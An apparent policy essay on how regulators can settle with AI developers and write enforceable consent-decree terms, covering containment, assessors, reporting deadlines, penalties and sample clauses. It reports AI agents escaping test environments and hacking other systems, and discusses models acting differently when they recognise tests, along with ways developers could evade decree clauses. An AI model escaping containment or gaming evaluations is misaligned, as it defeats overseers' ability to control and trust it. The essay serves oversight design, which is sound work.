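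Even a successful federal ban on state AI laws might not reduce a developer's penalty exposure much. The House's version spared general laws that apply to AI in the same way as to other products, so California could still have sued OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law, where penalties can reach billions. The company would have escaped SB 53's small penalties and its requirement to publish a safety framework that a regulator could hold it to.

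The states have shown that they will resist limits on their power to regulate AI. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025) records that 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about child safety in August 2025. When Connecticut Attorney General William Tong announced a later letter from nearly every attorney general, he promised to defend the states' right to regulate.

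Companies can also threaten to leave. OpenAI warned in 2024 that SB 1047, the stricter California bill, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. But consumer law applies wherever a company has customers, so moving its headquarters would not end its exposure in California. The threat works on officials who care about jobs and tax revenue. When Bonta announced his 2025 agreement with OpenAI, he listed the company's commitment to stay in California among the concessions he had won. Sam Altman wrote at the time that he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not "threaten to leave if sued". The commitment may be valuable to California, but it does not improve safety.

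Withholding a product is a more believable threat than moving an office. In 2024, Meta kept its newest multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Regulators can also use market access as leverage. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned four weeks later, before the authority had fined OpenAI, with new privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. The changes were modest, but OpenAI made them far faster than Facebook or Twitter responded to the threat of an FTC fine.

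Trial dates and investors can also push a company to settle sooner. Meta signed its settlement during a trial, and Anthropic agreed to pay the authors suing it as a trial approached. A company selling shares has to tell investors about serious government cases, so it has a reason to close them before the sale. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been preparing to go public.

A coalition of states adds to this pressure because it can offer a company an end to nearly all the states' claims. Each state that stays out makes that offer less valuable. New Mexico, for example, won $25 billion from Meta about six weeks after the national settlement. The separate suits that eleven states have filed against OpenAI raise its cost of fighting, but they also give it less reason to pay any one state well until the others are ready to settle.

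### Binding commitments in Europe

On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Both companies have disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had already asked them how they contain and test their models. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. The Commission's guidelines support the opposite reading, because they treat a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run. If the lawyers are right, the expected fine for such testing is close to zero, whatever the maximum.

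Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission settle with developers. The Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk (the Act's term for the most capable models) offers measures to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The developer avoids a finding that it broke the law, and the Commission gets a safety commitment without winning a case.

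EU competition and platform law work in much the same way but provide more clearly for what follows a broken promise.

| Law | Maximum fine, as a share of worldwide turnover | Express fine for breaking a binding commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Competition law (Regulation 1/2003) | 10% | Yes, up to 10% |
| Digital Services Act | 6% | Yes, up to 6% |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 3%, or €15 million if higher | None |

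Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer for not complying with a measure it "requested" under Article 93. The Commission could argue that a binding commitment counts as a requested measure, but a developer could reply that it had volunteered the commitment. The two older laws also let the Commission reopen a closed case if a company has broken its commitments or given misleading information, and Article 93 has no such clause. The Commission could address both problems in the text of its decision, though a court might not accept powers that the Act does not contain.

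Microsoft's case shows why the power to fine matters. In 2009 the company avoided a competition fine by promising to show European Windows users a screen offering rival browsers. A 2011 update left out the screen, and about 15 million users did not see it over 14 months. The European Commission, which had relied on Microsoft's own compliance reports, fined the company €561 million in 2013, about 1% of its annual revenue. When Amazon made binding commitments in 2022 about its treatment of independent sellers, the Commission required a monitoring trustee.

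Negotiating commitments can also waste years. Google made three successive offers in a case about its search results, and the Commission gave up on the third in 2014 after rivals objected. It fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017.

The quickest result came under the Digital Services Act. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that paid users in points for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards program within days. TikTok suspended it first, and 105 days after the case opened it made a binding commitment to withdraw the program from the EU permanently. The maximum fine, 6% of turnover, is the same in slower cases under that law, so the immediate threat to the feature seems a better explanation for the speed. However, TikTok had only just launched the program in France and Spain, so it gave up far less than OpenAI or Anthropic would by withdrawing a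 leading model.

### The objection that settlements bypass legislatures

Many critics think regulators already have too much bargaining power. If a statute lets an official claim billions, they argue, the official can make a company accept rules that no legislature passed. In a well-known American example from 1998, seven diesel engine manufacturers settled claims that they had cheated on emissions and agreed, among other things, to meet the 2004 standards by October 2002. EPA would have had to give notice and take public comment to bring the date forward by regulation.

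The objection is especially strong in California. Legislators deliberately kept SB 53's fines low, and the governor had vetoed the stricter SB 1047 the year before. An attorney general who threatened penalties of $2,500 per user to obtain the vetoed bill's testing rules would get around both decisions. The conditions in the Character.AI case raise a similar problem, because the states rely partly on companion-chatbot laws that only some of them have passed. A buyer running one nationwide app would probably apply the rules everywhere, including in states whose legislators never voted on them.

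Officials can reply that legislators also wrote the consumer laws and left them in force when they passed SB 53. A company can refuse to settle and go to trial, where judges have rarely awarded anything near the maximum. If companies discount theoretical penalties as heavily as their settlements suggest, the trillion-dollar claim gives officials less coercive power than critics fear. Anyone who argues that such claims do produce strong safety commitments has to take the critics' objection more seriously.

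The European Court of Justice has accepted that companies can agree to more than the law requires. De Beers, the diamond company, promised the European Commission that it would stop buying rough diamonds from its Russian rival Alrosa. Alrosa, which had not agreed to this and lost its largest customer, sued to overturn the Commission's decision to accept the promise. The court upheld the decision in 2010, reasoning that companies offering commitments knowingly accept that these may go beyond what the Commission could impose.

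Some settlement procedures let outsiders like Alrosa comment. The Commission must publish proposed competition commitments for comment before making them binding, and US antitrust law requires 60 days of public comment on a federal settlement. However, Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved Meta's settlement with the states on the day she received it, and Article 93 of the AI Act does not require public comment.

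## How to write terms for AI systems that a court can enforce

A developer can sign strict safety commitments and still escape them if a judge cannot tell what they require. Large penalties and trial dates help a regulator get the developer to sign, but after that the outcome depends on how the terms are written.

### How specific an order has to be

An injunction is a court order that requires or forbids conduct, and most consent decrees contain one. Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to state its terms specifically and describe the required or forbidden acts "in reasonable detail". The order itself must contain this description and cannot simply refer to the complaint or another document. State courts follow similar principles.

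Vague wording causes the most trouble when a government asks for a contempt ruling. The government must prove the breach by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court held that civil contempt is inappropriate where there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order barred the conduct. In 1967, the Court threw out a contempt ruling against a dockworkers' union because the order told the union to obey an arbitrator's award without explaining what the union had to do.

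*LabMD v. FTC* is the most important case for AI safety terms. LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory in Georgia, had exposed the personal data of about 9,300 patients through a file-sharing program on an employee's computer. In 2016 the FTC ordered it to maintain "a comprehensive information security program that is reasonably designed" to protect such data, as quoted in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Cease and Desist Order*. A federal appeals court threw out the order in June 2018, objecting that it contained no prohibitions and held LabMD to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness", according to Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Overturns FTC LabMD Order* explains that FTC orders need the same specificity as a court's injunction.

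The judges imagined the FTC trying to enforce the order. An FTC expert would testify that a reasonable program needed a certain feature, LabMD's expert would disagree, and the order would not mention the feature. If the judge hearing the case sided with the FTC, LabMD would have a new duty to include it, and after several such hearings the judge would be running LabMD's business.

A promise to "maintain adequate AI safeguards" would fail in the same way. Suppose a developer's agents escape from a test environment through an open network connection. The state's expert testifies that adequate safeguards include closing such connections, and the developer's expert answers that other laboratories leave them open so that agents can download software. Since both may be telling the truth, the judge would have a fair ground of doubt, and the developer would avoid contempt.

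Specific wording removes most of that argument:

| Vague term | Term that a judge can apply |
|---|---|
| Maintain adequate AI safeguards | Run hacking tests only on machines with no network route to the public internet |
| Test models appropriately before release | Run the listed tests 3,000 times on the version that customers will use, and send the assessor every result 15 days before release |
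| Report serious incidents promptly | Notify the attorney general within 24 hours after any employee or automated monitor records an escape |

The LabMD decision binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and it involved a company that had fought its order. A company that consents to a decree usually gives up the right to appeal its wording, but it can still argue at a contempt hearing that it understood a vague phrase differently. In response to the decision, the FTC announced in 2020 that its data security orders would name particular safeguards, such as access controls and encryption.

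Another problem with an order to "follow your published safety framework" is that the developer can rewrite the framework. The drafters should copy the relevant commitments into the decree. Test questions that need to stay secret can go into a sealed annex. A federal appeals court in California accepted one in a 1982 patent and trade secrets dispute because the defendant had a copy.

### Which systems the decree covers

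Computing power is the easiest threshold to apply, since developers record how much each training run uses. New York's frontier law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. But a developer can train a small model on a large model's answers and get much of the large model's ability with far less computing. The software around a model also affects what it can do. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has said that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

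A threshold based on what a model can do matches the danger more closely, but the two sides may disagree about the measurement. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR, the nonprofit evaluator, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. A later METR analysis of benchmark scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumed distribution of task difficulty. If a decree imposed duties at a factor of 2, nobody could prove by clear and convincing evidence that the developer had reached it.

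METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A decree can name in advance an assessor whose estimate decides such questions. For example, its duties could apply whenever the assessor judges that a model has probably crossed the threshold, and the developer could ask the court to overrule that judgment.

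The decree also has to cover models before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on experimental models that no customer had used. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version just before release could not have caught that incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's monitors and procedures as well as on the model. A decree limited to "released products" would miss both the experimental models and those monitors and procedures.

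### Duties to act and duties to reach a result

A duty to act requires the developer to take a specific step, such as running a test or disconnecting a machine. A breach is easy to prove because the developer either took the step or did not. But a developer can take every required step and still be unsafe. For example, it might run 3,000 tests and file the results on time, and still learn nothing because the tests were badly designed.

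A duty to reach a result specifies what must or must not happen and leaves the method to the developer's engineers. "No agent may enter an outside system without permission" is an example. Such a duty gives the developer a reason to fix dangers that nobody foresaw when the lawyers wrote the decree. But a court can enforce it only after something has gone wrong, and a careful developer may breach it through bad luck.

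A flat penalty can also discourage honesty. Suppose a developer owes $20 million for every escape, whoever finds it. A developer that finds an escape and keeps quiet pays only if someone else discovers it. If the decree instead sets the penalty at $1 million for an escape reported on time and $20 million for one the developer hid, hiding an escape saves money on average only when the chance of discovery is below 5%.

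That figure doesn't include the damage from publicity. If news of an escape would cost the developer $50 million in lost sales and private lawsuits, reporting it costs $51 million in total, and being caught hiding it costs $70 million. Staying silent is then cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above 73%. A discount for honesty is therefore not enough, and the assessor also needs direct access to the logs, which makes an escape much harder to hide.

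For a developer whose agents have already escaped once, the best terms are probably a few strict duties to act, backed by one duty to reach a result. A duty to disconnect test machines, for example, does not depend on how a model behaves, and an inspector can check compliance in an afternoon.

### What a test can prove

Tests give weaker assurance than they appear to. Suppose that a model goes through n independent trials without an escape. The highest escape rate p that is still consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, comes from:

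(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 clean trials, the true rate could still be one escape in 1,000. At that rate, a developer that ran 100,000 agent sessions could see 100 escapes. To show that it should expect no more than one escape in 100,000 sessions, it would need 300,000 clean trials. A decree should therefore state how many trials the developer must run, and should not allow it to remove other safeguards because it passed.

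The developer knows its systems best and can run tests cheaply, but it has an interest in choosing easy ones. A state attorney general's office rarely employs anyone with the expertise to choose demanding tests. That leaves the assessor, who can pick the tests from broad categories listed in the decree and replace them as models improve.

### The assessor's access and independence

The drafters have to decide who selects the assessor, who pays, what the assessor can see and whom the assessor can tell. Two arrangements that AI companies set up in late 2026 are useful models, though both were voluntary rather than court-ordered.

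On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access like that of its own employees. Six of them work in Anthropic's offices on company laptops and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions in certain categories and decides whether a passage falls into one. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as examples of these categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

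OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations a month later. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published the fullest account of its terms. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to examine a handful of models and a selection of internal tests. OpenAI decides on any request for more access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the program much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

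Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo's terms include a useful limit, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for delays before publication.

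| Arrangement | Who controls access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of research speed at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Anthropic could decline requests | Anthropic could redact anything not already public |
| METR's team inside Anthropic, since October 2026 | Roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk staff | Anthropic can redact in set categories |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI approves staff and requests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
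| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; employees' statements need confirmation |

The first row shows why the wording of a redaction clause matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep other developers from getting information that could speed them up. That concern is reasonable, and the redactions may all have been honest, but readers had to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

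A regulator can avoid this problem by requiring the assessor to send each complete report to the attorney general and publish a redacted version. Transluce's terms come close to this, since its unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit. The committee has power over releases, but it is part of the organization under review.

Pay is harder to settle. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, though companies supply access and free use of their models. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. This protects their independence, but a charity's budget limits how many people it can send. Under a decree, the developer could pay a fixed yearly sum into an account that the court controls. The assessor would then have no reason to please the developer and,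 because the sum is fixed, little reason to invent problems.

A decree also makes access harder to withdraw than it is under a voluntary program, because a developer that revokes court-ordered access risks contempt. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has whenever it chooses. The disadvantage of a decree is that engineers may speak less freely to someone who reports to the state, and may bring a lawyer. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, and a court cannot order that kind of openness.

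### Deadlines, penalties and holds

Existing laws provide a starting point for reporting deadlines. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours. The event that starts the clock matters more than the number of hours. If the clock starts when the company "determines" that an incident has occurred, the company can investigate for weeks before the deadline begins to run. If it had started with OpenAI's first recorded warning in the Hugging Face case, a 24-hour deadline would have required notice by June 28, about two weeks before the attack.

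Courts enforce stipulated penalties. In 1997 a federal appeals court upheld about $1.3 million in such penalties against Robert Krilich, an Illinois property developer who had missed a consent decree's deadline for creating a wetland. The rising daily charges common in EPA decrees suit late reports. They are less suitable for the deliberate release of an untested model, which needs a large charge on the first day because low early rates make a short breach cheap.

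The decree can also stop the developer from releasing or using a model until it fixes a fault. This works even if nobody knows how much the developer gains from the breach. But it gives the assessor a lot of power, since wrongly refusing to lift the hold could cost the developer millions of dollars a day. The decree should therefore set a deadline for the assessor's decision and let the developer go to the judge if the assessor misses it.

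### New owners and bankruptcy

Rule 65(d) extends an injunction to a company's officers, employees and agents, and to others who know of the order and actively help the company breach it. It does not automatically cover a buyer of the company's models. In 1973 the Supreme Court let a labor agency enforce an order against a company that had bought a bottling business while knowing about the case, but a regulator shouldn't have to rely on that precedent. The decree can forbid the developer from selling a covered model unless the buyer agrees to take over the decree's duties.

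A bankruptcy court may let a company sell assets free of earlier claims, as Character.AI requested. The state would have to object in that court, and a written condition on sales would strengthen its case. To secure payment, the developer can give the state a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay on demand. The bank pays even if the developer is bankrupt, so the state need not wait behind other creditors.

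### A sample set of clauses

These clauses are for an invented developer with annual revenue of $10 billion. Its agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. One day's revenue is $27.4 million ($10 billion ÷ 365).

1. Covered models. A covered model is the model that escaped, any model that the Developer derives from it or trains on its outputs, and any other model that the Developer trains with more than 10^25 operations. It also includes any model that the Assessor finds at least as capable as the escaped model on a test in Annex A. The duties begin when the Developer first runs a model with software tools. Companies under common control with the Developer count as the Developer.

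2. Containment. The Developer shall test the hacking abilities of a covered model only on machines that have no network route to the public internet or to the Developer's other systems. It shall keep complete logs, including the model's written reasoning, for 24 months.

3. Escapes. No agent running on a covered model shall enter a computer system outside its assigned environment without the system owner's written permission. Any such entry is an escape, whether or not it causes harm.

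4. Tests. Before employees use a covered model outside the test environment, and again before any customer uses it, the Assessor shall run at least 3,000 trials of the tests in Annex A. The Assessor shall use the same version of the model and the same surrounding software that employees or customers will use. If an agent escapes in any trial, the Developer shall fix the cause and the Assessor shall repeat the tests.

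5. Assessor. The Attorney General shall choose the Assessor from three qualified candidates. The Developer may object only on grounds of security, confidentiality or conflict of interest. It shall pay $15 million a year into an account that the court controls, and give the Assessor the same access as its own risk staff. The Assessor may interview employees without managers or company lawyers present. Until two years after the Assessor's work ends, the Developer shall not hire the Assessor's staff or invest in its organization.

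6. Reports. The Developer shall notify the Attorney General and the Assessor within 24 hours after any employee or automated monitor records evidence of an escape, and shall send a full account within 15 days. The Assessor shall send complete reports to the Attorney General every three months and publish a redacted version 30 days later. The Developer may propose redactions of customer data, legal advice and technical details that would help someone attack a system or copy a model. The Assessor shall decide, and either side may appeal to the court.

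7. Hold. After an escape or a missed test, the Developer shall not release the model or use it outside the test environment until the Assessor confirms in writing that the Developer has fixed the fault. If the Assessor has not decided within 15 days, the Developer may ask the court to do so.

8. Penalties. For a late report, the Developer shall pay $25,000 a day for 10 days, $100,000 a day for the next 20 and $250,000 a day after that. For an escape, it shall pay $1 million if it gave notice on time and $20 million if it did not. For using or releasing a model in breach of clause 4 or 7, it shall pay one day's revenue immediately, plus 5% of a day's revenue for each of the first 10 days, 10% for each of the next 20 and 25% for each day after that. Days of breach within any 12 months count as one continuous breach. The Attorney General may also seek contempt.

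9. Security. The Developer shall maintain a letter of credit for $300 million, on which the Attorney General may draw after a court order.

10. Buyers. The Developer shall not transfer a covered model until the buyer has filed with the court a written promise to comply with this judgment.

11. Updates. Every six months the Assessor shall propose changes to Annex A. Either side may object within 30 days, and the court shall then decide. The existing annex remains in force until the Assessor files the new one with the court.

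12. Term. This judgment ends after five years, plus one year for each breach of clause 4, 6 or 7 that the court finds. The Developer may ask the court to end it after three years without a breach.

### What a 60-day breach would cost

Suppose the developer releases a new model 60 days before the assessor clears it. The model brings in an extra $5 million a day, half of which is profit. Releasing early earns the developer $2.5 million a day, or $150 million in all.

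At a flat $25,000 a day, the developer would owe $1.5 million and keep 99% of the gain. Under clause 8 the penalty, in days of revenue, is:

1 + (10 × 5%) + (20 × 10%) + (30 × 25%) = 11 days, or $301 million

That is about twice the gain. But the developer may hope that nobody notices, so the last column gives the chance of detection at which the expected penalty equals the gain.

| Length of breach | Gain | Penalty under clause 8 | Chance of detection needed |
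|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $25 million | $41 million | 61% |
| 30 days | $75 million | $96 million | 78% |
| 60 days | $150 million | $301 million | 50% |

The first-day charge makes a large difference because, without it, a developer would pay $13.7 million for a 10-day breach that brought in $25 million. The scale is weakest around day 30, just before the highest rate begins, so a state that doubted it could detect a breach would want that rate to start earlier.

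A public release is hard to hide, so the chance of detection is probably close to 100%. Internal use is easier to hide, and its value is harder to estimate because it comes from faster research rather than sales. Brinsa reports METR's judgment that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. Without any AI help, the pace would fall from 2 times the earlier rate to 1.2 times. In 60 days the company would make the progress it now makes in 36, leaving it 24 days behind. At $2.5 million a day, that delay would cost $60 million, a fifth of the penalty. A hold on one model would cost less, because staff could keep using older ones.

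The penalty could still be too small. If customers who switch to a rival during the 60 days never come back, the delay might cost another $200 million, and the total gain from breaching would be $350 million. No fixed scale can cover every such case, which is why clause 7 also blocks the release and clause 8 keeps contempt available. A report that is 60 days late would cost much less, $9.75 million, which is enough to get a compliance department's attention but not to threaten the company.

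### How a developer could get around the clauses

The tests in clause 4 are the easiest to defeat, possibly without anyone at the company intending it. A model that recognizes a test may behave well during it and differently in actual use. Apollo Research reports from its joint studies with OpenAI that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior. If the model recognized the tests, the 3,000 clean trials would measure only how it acts when it thinks it is being watched, and the escape rate calculated from them would be meaningless. Training the model on the tests would make them equally uninformative.

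The assessor can make tests harder for the model to detect by building them from records of real work and keeping them secret until they are run. Comparing test results with logs of ordinary use can also reveal whether the model behaves differently when tested. None of these methods is reliable enough to depend on alone. The containment duty in clause 2 is a better protection, because a machine with no route to the internet stays disconnected whether or not the model detects the test.

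A developer's lawyers can use a decree's definitions to get around it. The developer could call a hacking test "research", describe a release to 5,000 customers as a "preview", or train a new model with slightly fewer than 10^25 operations. If the decree defined an escape by the damage it caused, a developer could argue that agents that only read files had not escaped. SB 53 has a similar gap, which left the Hugging Face intrusion below its reporting threshold. The sample clauses define a release by whether any customer uses the model and an escape by whether an agent entered a system, because a witness can answer both questions with yes or no. The lower compute boundary leaves a smaller gap, and the assessor's capability finding covers part of it.

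An assessor with friends at the developer could undermine every other clause. Gyges notes that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts laboratory staff. He argues that accountants with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from its audit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they review or depend on it financially, but friendships are harder to regulate. Financial ties can also form later. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four outside organizations, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

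Clause 5 addresses financial conflicts of interest by banning hiring and investment. A strict ban on social ties might leave no qualified assessor, because few people can evaluate frontier models and many of them have worked together. METR found fault with Anthropic's claims in 2026, which is some evidence that acquaintances can criticize each other's work. A state could have a second organization repeat a tenth of the assessor's work each year and could replace the assessor if the results differ too much.

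The remaining clauses have weaknesses too:

| Clause | How the developer could get around it | Protection in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 2, containment | Leave a "temporary" connection for software updates | No exception for temporary connections |
| 6, reports | Tell staff to discuss warnings by phone, so that nobody records them | A record by an automated monitor also starts the clock |
| 6, redactions | Label embarrassing findings as confidential | The assessor decides, and the state sees everything |
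| 7, hold | Overwhelm the assessor with documents, then go to court on day 16 | The judge decides whether the developer has fixed the fault |
| 8, penalties | Stop on day 10 and start again on day 12 at the low rate | Days within 12 months count together |
| 10, buyers | License the model instead of selling it | Partial: a court might not treat a license as a transfer |
| 11, updates | Object to every new test | The old tests stay in force, though they may be out of date |

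The phone calls are the hardest of these to prevent. A company that wants to avoid leaving a written trace usually can, at least until an employee complains. The assessor's private interviews help, as do laws that protect whistleblowers.

### The case against freezing technical terms for ten years

Meta's decree with the states lasts ten years, and FTC orders often last 20. A ten-year decree signed with an AI developer in December 2016 would have come six months before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its drafters would probably have required tests of image classifiers and game-playing programs. By 2026 the developer could have passed every test without showing whether its agents could break into another company's systems.

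An outdated test can waste money and engineers' time. It can also do harm, because it lets the developer point to a pass when a critic raises a danger the test doesn't cover. A compute threshold can also become outdated, since developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. The European Union anticipated this in its AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk but lets the Commission change the figure.

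A party that asks a court to modify an old decree may not succeed. In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the Supreme Court required a significant change in facts or law, and held that a change the party had expected when it signed would ordinarily not count. Everybody who signs an AI decree today expects the technology to change, so a regulator that leaves out a procedure for updates might not be able to rely on rapid progress in AI to get the decree modified.

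Decrees also tend to last longer than they are useful. In 2018 the Justice Department began reviewing nearly 1,300 antitrust judgments that were still in force, some of them against companies that no longer existed.

A serious argument for long terms is that a developer can wait out a short decree, and a new attorney general may not care enough to renew it. Twitter's fine came more than 11 years after its first FTC order. If that order had expired after five years, the FTC could not have fined the company for much of what it did. Frequent updates also have a drawback, because a developer that cannot price its future duties when it signs will pay or concede less to settle.

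Different parts of the decree should last for different lengths of time. Duties to report escapes, keep logs and admit an assessor will still make sense in ten years whatever the models look like, and a state with enough bargaining power could reasonably ask for ten years instead of the five in clause 12. The tests and thresholds belong in an annex that the assessor revises every six months. The revisions should stay within limits that the judge has approved, such as the subjects of the tests and the maximum number of trials, because a court cannot give an assessor unlimited power to write new orders. Filing each revision with the court also keeps the whole command in the order, as Rule 65(d) requires.
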